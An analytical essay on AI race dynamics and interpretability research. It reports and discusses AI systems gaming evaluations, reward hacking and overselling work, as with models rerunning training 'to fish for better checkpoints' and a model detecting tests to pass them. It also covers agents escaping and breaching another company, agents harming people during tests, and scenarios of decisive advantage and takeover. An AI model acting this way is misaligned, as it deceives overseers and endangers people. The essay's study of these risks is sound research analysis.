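Computing power is the largest American advantage. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. They also report that additions of new capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate a sevenfold increase takes a little over two years (2.5^2.1 ≈ 7), so China would be about two years behind if computing power alone determined capability and both countries' supplies grew equally fast. The measured lag is at most a third of that. Some of the difference must come from the channels above, and some from how the American total is split among competing companies and used to serve customers.

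Export controls on chips are supposed to preserve this advantage, but smugglers get around them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Amodei hoped in 2025 that well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years. The lead is shorter than that, but with smuggling on this scale, we can't say the controls have been well enforced.

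Money helps a leader stay ahead because it buys more computing power, and a successful product brings in more money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue attracts further investment. It also predicts that closed developers will gain from training directly on user feedback. A company that gives away its model's weights gets less of this feedback because other people run the model.

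Secrecy has had mixed results. Epoch lists the training computation of most of Anthropic's and Google's 2025 models as unknown, while it has confident estimates for DeepSeek's. But OpenAI's silence about o1 delayed DeepSeek by only a few months. A leader can hide even the existence of a new method only by keeping the model itself secret and giving up the revenue from it.

AI systems that speed up research could become a leader's strongest protection, because the leader has the best ones first and doesn't have to share them. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, which could be a sign of AI-driven progress, but they rightly treat it as a single data point.

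According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. A three-month lead today is therefore almost twice as large in capability as it would have been in 2023, but it gives no more time for safety work that proceeds at a human pace.

### Who has led since 2023

We can measure how long a lead lasts by counting the days from when a model sets a record until another developer matches it. The first row of this table uses the Artificial Analysis index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had passed every earlier model by March 2024. The other rows use Epoch's index. The table leaves out records from the first eight months of 2026.

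| Leader and model | Date of release | First rival to match it | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | March 2023 | Anthropic, March 2024 | Up to 12 months |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | OpenAI, September 12, 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI, o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek, January 20, 2025 | 130 days |
| OpenAI, o1 | December 17, 2024 | Google, March 31, 2025 | 104 days |
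| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | OpenAI, April 16, 2025 | 16 days |
| OpenAI, o3 | April 16, 2025 | xAI, July 9, 2025 | 84 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Google, November 18, 2025 | 103 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | Anthropic, by October 23, 2026 | Under two months |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | OpenAI, about November 17, 2026 | About a week |

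Many of these scores have error margins of two or three points, so some of the dates could easily be wrong by weeks. A developer can keep the lead for longer than any single row shows by releasing a better model before a rival catches up, as OpenAI did for much of 2025.

Yudkowsky wanted a careful leader to be at least a year ahead, and preferably two. Only GPT-4's lead comes near one year. If we add the seven months OpenAI held it back, and assume that Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus immediately, the real lead could have been about 19 months. But OpenAI had this lead when far fewer companies were spending heavily on such models, and GPT-4 was far from AGI, so the extra time did little to help make AGI safe.

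The United States as a whole has a longer lead than any one American company. China's largest lag on Epoch's index was 14 months. It lagged by eight months in CAISI's tests, and the real gap could be a year if American developers hold models back four months longer than Chinese developers do. By Raschka's measure, China is only about three months behind, so a one-year gap would require American developers to hold models back nine months longer, which is hard to believe. Those three months would also be the current joint lead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they carried out Alexander's Plan C together.

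Even a major discovery may not give a developer a much longer lead than the recent ones. The reasoning models that began with o1-mini and o1-preview are the best recent test of this, because they changed how the whole industry trains its systems. OpenAI had the idea first and far more computing power than DeepSeek, but its lead lasted only 130 days.

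## Would arriving first settle the contest for good?

OpenAI led in reasoning models for 130 days, and by the end it had a better product and a new rival in DeepSeek. A developer with AGI would gain much more from a lead of the same length only if far more could happen in that time. People who expect the first AGI to end the race usually think far more could happen, because AI systems would by then be improving AI.

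The usual form of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination, and asks whether the front-runner would get one. The answer depends on how the lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts two weeks and the next project is three months behind, the leader has a superintelligence before the follower's takeoff begins. If it lasts ten years, the two projects go through nearly all of it together, and others probably join them. If it lasts some months, the leader may or may not gain a decisive advantage.

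A front-runner that reached AGI months before its rivals might have time to stop their projects and set up a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Much of the disagreement is about this use of the advantage, which is a separate step from gaining it.

### What three months are worth

Suppose the follower reaches each level of capability a fixed number of months after the leader. The leader then has 2^(L/D) times the follower's capability, where L is the lead and D is the time capability takes to double. Capability here means effective computing power, or computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it.

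| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Three months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| One year | 4 | 16 | About 4,100 |

A three-month lead is therefore minor at roughly today's pace, but large if the doubling time falls to a month. Anthropic's last lead over OpenAI lasted one week, which is little advantage at any doubling time in the table.

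Even a ratio of 8 may not be decisive. The United States has seven times as much AI computing power as China, and that has not settled the contest between them, though the American share is split among several companies. The ratio would matter more if the leader had crossed a capability threshold that the other developer had not. For example, if only the leader's system could break into any military network, it would be worth more than eight systems that almost could.

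The ratio is also temporary. Suppose capability doubles every month for half a year and then, as the easy improvements run out, every six months again. With a three-month lead, the leader is eight times as capable as the follower only from the third month to the sixth. By the ninth month the follower has had the same burst, and the ratio is back to 1.4. The victory lasts only if the leader does something before then to stop the follower from catching up.

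### The software feedback loop

AI would have to take over nearly all of AI research for the doubling time to fall from six months to one. The doubling time would keep falling after that only if each improvement sped up research by more than the next improvement got harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that both could happen without new chips.

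The argument starts with a system that can automate all of AI research. Soon after building it, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump at once. The automated researchers would then improve the software they run on, allowing the same chips to run more or better researchers, which would improve the software again. But researchers pick the easiest improvements first, so later ones would be harder to find, which would tend to slow this cycle.

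The balance between the two depends on the returns to software research, which Davidson and Houlden call r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that effort per month is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In this table, the first doubling takes six months and there is no initial jump.

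| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Software gain before a doubling takes one month | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1 | Equally long | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 47,000-fold | Nearly four years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 36-fold | About 17 months |

An r above 1 is therefore not enough. If r is only slightly above 1, software has to improve by a factor of tens of thousands before progress gets really fast, and it may first reach the limit of what those chips can do. Davidson and Houlden therefore also model the distance to that limit and the size of the initial jump. A sixfold jump on the first day would immediately cut the doubling time to a month, and r would then only determine how long it stayed there.

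Eth and Davidson estimate the balance by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They find that software has probably grown faster, which puts r above 1. But researchers were also getting more computing power for their experiments over the same period, so some of the progress that the method credits to people must have come from chips, and in the scenario the number of chips is fixed. Eth and Davidson treat that limit as one of two major obstacles, along with the months it takes to train each new generation. They think there are plausible ways around both, since better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs need less computing power. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether r would stay above 1.

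### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code by May, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On one fixed task, making a small model's training code run faster, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, and they closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% two researchers had closed in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

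OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to increase as fast as these numbers, partly because computing power limits how many experiments anyone can run.

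Companies have an interest in how such figures look, and surveying their staff is a poor way to check them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people tend to answer such questions poorly.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews. Lorica (2026) summarises the main results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup could be from 1.1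 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

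If the doubling time was six months, progress at twice the speed brings it down to three, and a three-month lead is then worth a ratio of 2. Getting to 8 takes another threefold acceleration, which is harder than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Software is only one source of progress, so for progress to double while computing power grows as before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, in the simple model that Cotra uses, the gain in labour has to be roughly the square of the gain in software. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at a gain of about ten. (Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.)

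By the same reasoning, a one-month doubling time would require progress to be six times as fast as it was originally. Software would have to improve about 8.5 to 11 times as fast, and labour would have to become some 70 to 120 times as productive. If people still do a tenth of the old work at their old speed, labour can't become more than ten times as productive. For a hundredfold gain, they can do at most a hundredth of it. So a one-month doubling time more or less requires AI to do everything, including the work it is still bad at.

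That part is judgement, and researchers tried to measure it in several tests in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one it had never seen. The human method has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% before Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

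Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5's own notes describe these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Somebody would have to check all such work by hand, which would remove part of the benefit of automating it. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher but still fell short, even though it seems to have memorized the human method from its training data.

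Other tests support the same conclusion. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. In November, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

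These failures are compatible with the doubling of speed at Anthropic. Most progress in AI is incremental, as Anthropic argues, and a company can go much faster if people choose the experiments and AI runs them. Two case studies and one rediscovered method are also a small sample, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. When Anthropic tested models on moments where its researchers had taken a wrong turn, the share of cases where the model suggested a better next step rose from 51% to 64% in about five months. Anthropic picked moments when people had done badly, so this doesn't show that the models have better judgement than people, but it does suggest that their judgement is improving along with their other abilities. Cotra's naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year. The evidence so far supports a shorter doubling time, but not yet one as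 short as a month.

### Whether the innovations stay with the leader

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the matter with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that one project could outrun the rest of the world, however fast AI improves. He thinks progress comes mostly from many small innovations that people make in many places and that then spread. A project that relied on its own ideas would be competing with everyone else's combined. On this view, AI may well transform the economy very quickly, but it would do so for many developers at about the same time.

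The record since 2023 mostly supports Hanson's view, because every method that gave a developer a lead reached its rivals within months. Anthropic seems to worry about this. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Automated research could change this, because discoveries spread partly through people. If AI systems make the discoveries inside one company's data centres, fewer employees know about them, and the AI systems can't take jobs elsewhere. But theft would become much more valuable, because a spy could take the system that does the leader's research, rather than a single method such as how to build a reasoning model. Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive advantage, warns in *Situational Awareness* that if China stole a copy of an automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion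 and might finish first by being less careful.

Scott Alexander argued in a 2023 post, "Most technologies aren't races", that electricity, cars and computers changed the world, but no country dominated the others because it had them slightly sooner. He allowed for an exception if AI takes off very fast, so the argument again depends on the doubling time. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that all three had been races with clear winners, and noted that the American advantage in cars lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s, through two world wars. Another commenter replied that the United States led in cars because it had a far better economy, and that the technology was easy to copy.

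The second commenter has the better explanation, and I think most historians would agree, but the first makes a point that matters for AI. Rivals could not copy the factories quickly. If AGI lets a country build an industrial base that others need decades to match, its advantage could last after the secret gets out. That advantage would then depend on how quickly AGI can get things built.

### Factories, submarines and the Gulf War

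Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost tens of thousands. He thinks superintelligence could pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive.

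By this argument, present leads are far too short to produce a gap like the one in the Gulf War. If a century of military progress takes a decade, each month of lead is worth ten months of technology. A three-month lead is then worth two and a half years, and an eight-month lead, the longest recent estimate of China's lag, is worth less than seven. To match the Gulf War gap, either the lead would have to grow or progress would have to be several times faster still. Aschenbrenner does think that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, since the first superintelligence might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking alone.

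Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A rival that can still destroy the leader's cities isn't dominated, even if its conventional forces are far weaker. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence too, with sensors that find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that such schemes could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others they cite expect procurement and production to delay even the most brilliant ideas.

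The leader has little time for any of this. In the example above, its eightfold advantage lasted three months, and nobody has designed, built and deployed a continental missile defence that quickly. AGI would presumably speed this up, but a new factory needs machines, electricity and chips, most of which come from other factories that still work at the old speed. Even Anthropic, which expects fast progress, lists chip production and the electricity grid among the things that might slow AI down. Plans that need the least construction, such as hacking, are therefore most likely to fit inside a short lead. But they are also hard to test in advance, and the consequences of an attack that only nearly disabled a nuclear deterrent would be enormous.

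An overwhelming victory doesn't necessarily settle a contest for good either. The US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks supporters of racing what the winner would do before its rivals catch up. Winning shortens the time available, because once one country has AGI, the others know that it is possible, have a good idea of how to build it, and have every reason to hurry. Branwen also asks who "you" refers to in "you will have won", since a government may override a company's plan, and a newly elected government may drop its predecessor's. In Branwen's view, asking the AGI for a plan doesn't solve the problem, because if the winner isn't willing to carry out the only plans that would work, the AGI will just suggest the same ones.

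The atomic bomb is one good historical test of whether arriving first settles a contest. The United States exploded the first one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. For those 49 months, only the United States had the most powerful weapon in the world, a lead far longer than any in AI so far.

The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. Branwen grants that this was a real plan for keeping nuclear supremacy, despite its other faults, but says it was never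 going to happen.

The monopoly also ended sooner than the United States expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA did not yet know about it and still considered 1953 the most likely date.

The lesson for AGI is less clear, because there are two explanations for why the American atomic monopoly achieved so little. One is that the monopoly was never decisive. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946 and roughly fifty in mid-1948, and slow bombers had to deliver them. The Harmon report, an American military study of May 1949, concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself bring about surrender. If this explanation is right, a leader with a much stronger technology could still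 succeed where the United States failed.

The other explanation is that the Americans could have settled the contest by force but chose not to, because it would have meant killing millions of people who had recently been their allies. This explanation would apply to AGI too, as long as people give the orders.

The comparison is weak in other ways. Unlike an atomic bomb, AGI would help design its successor, so a lead in AGI would tend to grow in a way that the American lead in 1945 did not. Bombs were also slow to make, while a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Both differences make a decisive advantage more likely. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, and China has them today. The United States failed to turn its nuclear lead into dominance, and a leader in AGI would start from a harder position. A rival that expected to lose might also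 attack before the lead became decisive.

Bostrom also discusses the American nuclear monopoly but draws a different lesson. Leaders of states hold back from using an advantage because they fear failure, disagree with one another, care about casualties and are often content with less than everything. A superintelligence with its own goals might have none of these inhibitions, and would then be much more likely to use its advantage. This is a serious objection to taking reassurance from how the monopoly ended in 1949. But it is a poor argument for racing, because in this scenario the AI wins, rather than whoever built it.

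If an AGI obeys its developer, the best reply to Branwen is that a superintelligence might find options much less harmful than von Neumann's. A country that could disable every rival AI project without killing anyone or giving the rivals a chance to retaliate might do it. Aschenbrenner proposes a milder approach, an offer to China modeled on the help with peaceful nuclear technology that the United States later offered to countries that gave up the bomb. The nuclear offer slowed the spread of the weapons, but it came after the US monopoly had ended, and the Soviet Union kept its bombs.

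## Does understanding its systems speed a developer up or slow it down?

Understanding its systems can help a leading developer make them safe with less time and effort, but this helps only if gaining that understanding doesn't use up the lead. Researchers disagree about whether it would. The work may slow down careful developers while careless ones skip it, or it may save at least as much time as it takes, because people who know how a system works can improve it faster and trust it with more of their research.

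### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra time and money needed to build a safe system rather than an unsafe one, plus any performance lost. Studying the current model adds to this tax because it takes up researchers and chips that could be used to develop the next one. A developer that insists on explanations may also have to reject designs that work but that nobody can explain, as MIRI's 2017 strategy required.

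*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an extreme version of this trade, called "microscope AI". Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict data but never let it act. They look inside it to find out what it has learned, then use that knowledge themselves. A microscope version of Google Translate would give people the linguistic knowledge inside the system rather than translations.

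Olah agreed that microscopes would probably lose to systems that act. But Hubinger writes that if the largest AI coalition had a strong lead, it might be able to keep using microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to align systems that act. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, was less convinced that microscopes would be useful at all. Go players had learned a lot from the moves of superhuman programs, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one.

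### Deliberate design and trust

Olah's more practical hope was for what he called deliberate design. Researchers mostly improve AI systems by trying many techniques and keeping whatever raises the score. If they understood why a model works, they could improve it on purpose and better anticipate how it might fail. Olah also expected this understanding to change standards. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood might not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but after seeing a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing.

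In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Olah explained how understanding models could speed up research. An ordinary experiment gives a researcher one or two bits of information, because it shows little more than whether the model's error went up or down. Understanding the model could provide orders of magnitude more. In principle, finding the right one of about 1,000 possible fixes takes at least ten one-bit experiments, but a single experiment that yields ten bits could be enough.

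Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which the neurons that detect curved surfaces form in one place. Anyone who wanted the network to judge curvature better might add neurons there. But Olah admitted that while his team was working this out, somebody else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

Understanding could also help a developer by letting it trust its AI with more work. This matters far more now than in 2019, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research and people have to check that work. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) predicts that the quality of oversight will determine how much people can trust systems that work alone on long tasks.

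The two accounts predict different things.

| What to look at | If understanding is mainly a tax | If understanding mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| How developers design new models | By trial and error, with interpretability used only to inspect the results | Partly from what they found inside earlier models |
| Who funds the research | Developers that worry about safety | Also developers that care only about winning |
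| How much AI work people check | About as much as before | Less, without more errors getting through |
| What happens under competitive pressure | Interpretability teams shrink or turn to quick fixes | Interpretability teams grow |

The ranking of developers is weak evidence either way. Anthropic has put interpretability at the centre of its work since its founding and is roughly level with OpenAI at the front. Anthropic may have reached that position because of this research, or it may be able to fund the research because it is successful.

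### The break-even point

A developer that diverts a share s of its effort to understanding its systems has 1 − s left for the rest of its research. If output is proportional to effort, that research must become more productive by a fraction s/(1 − s) to make up for the diverted effort.

| Share of effort diverted | Gain in productivity needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
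| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

A developer that diverts 20% of its effort to interpretability needs the rest to become 25% more productive to keep the same pace. It needs a smaller gain if the interpretability team takes people but hardly any computing power. In Cotra's simple model of labour and experiments, losing 20% of the researchers slows progress by only about 11%, and a 12% gain makes up for it.

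The later a gain in productivity arrives, the larger it has to be. Suppose a race lasts 24 months and a developer diverts 20% of its effort to understanding its systems throughout. To finish on time, it needs a 33% gain in productivity if the gain arrives after six months, 50% after 12 months and 100% after 18. If the gain hasn't arrived by the end of the first year, the developer is 2.4 months of work behind at that point. Most record-setting models since 2023 have led for about four months or less, so a developer could easily lose its lead before the gain made up for the lost work, even if it eventually would have.

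A developer could probably make up the time it spends on understanding its systems most quickly by reducing the time it spends on checking. Suppose AI agents do the research, and staff divide their time between directing the agents and checking what they produce. If checking takes 40% of that time, a company that moves a fifth of its staff to interpretability gets back to its original pace once the new tools cut checking to 25% of the remaining staff's time. If checking takes 60%, cutting it to 50% is enough. If it takes only 10%, the company can't regain its pace even by ending checks entirely. A developer therefore gains more from understanding its systems as AI does more of the work, as long as people still have to check it.

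AI research may already be approaching that point. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AI agents that do sloppy work and oversell it. The essay is based largely on one heavy user's experience with long, hard-to-check tasks, and it acknowledges that such problems are more common and more visible in that setting. But open-ended research consists mostly of tasks like these, and the models Epoch AI tested inflated their results in much the same way.

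### Faults that looking inside has found

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the clearest success so far. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found the pattern of internal activity that went with the model's suspicion that it was being tested. When they subtracted that pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

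The researchers had repaired a broken safety test, which more testing from the outside could not easily have done. The repair did not make Sonnet 4.5 a better product, and it gave Anthropic more to worry about before the release. Finding a fault usually slows a developer down at first, and it saves time overall only if the fault would have caused more trouble later.

Tools for finding such faults have improved a good deal since 2019. That year, Olah's team was practising with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered an image network, for instance so that it classified pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher had to find the change using only interpretability tools. In 2025, Amodei described a version with a language model, in which several teams found a flaw that Anthropic had planted, some of them partly by examining the model's internals.

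Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (May 2026) had AI agents do the auditing in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method uses two copies of the model being studied. The first turns the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state, into a written description. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate recovery, so the description has to contain information about the internal state. Agents with this tool were better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic also used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

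That training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the tool can invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for, and that nobody can trace a description back to the activity behind it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their examples with independent methods. That is a reasonable answer for a few case studies, but a company that had to check every finding this way would lose much of the time the tool saves.

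Reward hacking may be the best example of a safety problem that is also a commercial one. A model reward hacks when it collects the reward in training without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without making it work. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes (small programs that read a model's activations) to detect it while the model runs, using little compute.

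A probe like this can save time without being perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the results from AI research agents depend on cheating, and that a probe flags 90% of these and 5% of the honest ones. People then have to check only 13.5% of the results, and one result in 100 is bad but gets through. A company in a hurry might gladly accept that rate, but it would be terrible if one of the missed cases was an agent breaking out of the company's systems. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fund partial understanding, but getting the rest, which matters most for preventing a catastrophe, may still slow them down.

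In each of these cases, people found faults in models that others had built by the usual methods, which isn't deliberate design in Olah's sense. In 2019 he thought his best example of a capability gain was work on checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images. Researchers traced the patterns to the way networks enlarge an image, and changed that step. He noted that even this work was less about raising a benchmark score than about getting a model to do what people intended.

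### What the work has cost

OpenAI gave the best-known measurement of an alignment tax in 2022, when it used human feedback to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The new models, called InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, though OpenAI removed much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. Despite this tax, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This method of alignment didn't require anyone to understand how the model worked inside.

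The main drawback of interpretability work has been effort that produced little. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a network's activity into distinct concepts. The team expected classifiers built on these concepts to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. Attempts to make models forget particular knowledge also went poorly. The team says the method has been of some use for making discoveries, and attributes the slow progress to not testing it on practical tasks early enough. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* concludes that, across the wider field, such maps of a model's concepts generally failed to beat simpler methods at useful tasks such as lie detection.

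Developers therefore have to compare interpretability with simpler precautions rather than with doing nothing. For example, after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, they breached another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running. Henry also searched the two main reports on the incident, which total 142 pages, and found no mention of interpretability. OpenAI evidently reached the front of the field, and later investigated its worst accident, without depending on interpretability tools.

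Untrustworthy systems also slow a developer down. AISI stopped its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations in August after agents took unauthorised actions against real people during its tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several teams worked on the problem until about October 1, when most testing could resume. A developer that had to stop for two months would lose most of a three-month lead. But AISI resumed testing with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests, none of which required a better understanding of the models.

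Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on poor security as well. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier reports, and they persisted. It now argues that lasting progress requires understanding how misalignment arises. This is plausible, since better security doesn't stop the next model from having the same tendencies, but the benefits of understanding would come later than those of better security.

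### Whether customers pay for it

Amodei made the commercial case for interpretability in 2025. Banks and operators of safety-critical systems avoid AI for some purposes because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes, and the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions. A company that could reliably explain its models' decisions would have these markets to itself for a while. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to "create a unique advantage", and told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too.

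This was a seller's forecast rather than sales data. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in annualized revenue, but its customers may just like how well its models write code. A bank that wants reliability may also not care how the developer achieves it. If extensive testing and a human reviewer bring the error rate down far enough, a rival can win the contract without understanding its model. The mortgage market is a better test, because the law there requires the explanation itself. Goodfire's business suggests some demand for interpretability as a product, including in the life sciences, where a model that predicts well may have learned biology that people would like to know.

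### How far understanding had come by December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to explain a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model completely had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

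Twenty months earlier, Amodei had felt the field was on the verge of cracking interpretability "in a big way". Anthropic's researchers had by then found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion. Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete explanation a year before Lindsey's announcement because even getting close still felt far out of reach. Two of the best-resourced teams in the field have turned from the kind of understanding MIRI asked for to something more like medical diagnosis. The tax account predicts this shift under competitive pressure, though Lindsey's stated reason is that safety work now urgently needs these tools.

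Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, is much more optimistic. The old fear was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the share depends on what counts as one job.

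Cammarata also gives the strongest evidence against the idea that developers must choose between designs that work and designs that people can understand. When researchers first studied InceptionV1's last layer, they could make sense of almost none of its neurons. Engineers later changed how they build networks, purely to help deep layers learn better. With the same size and training data, those changes made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If this holds for frontier language models, improving performance will remove some of the extra work of making them understandable. But knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing why a model with a vast number of them deceived someone.

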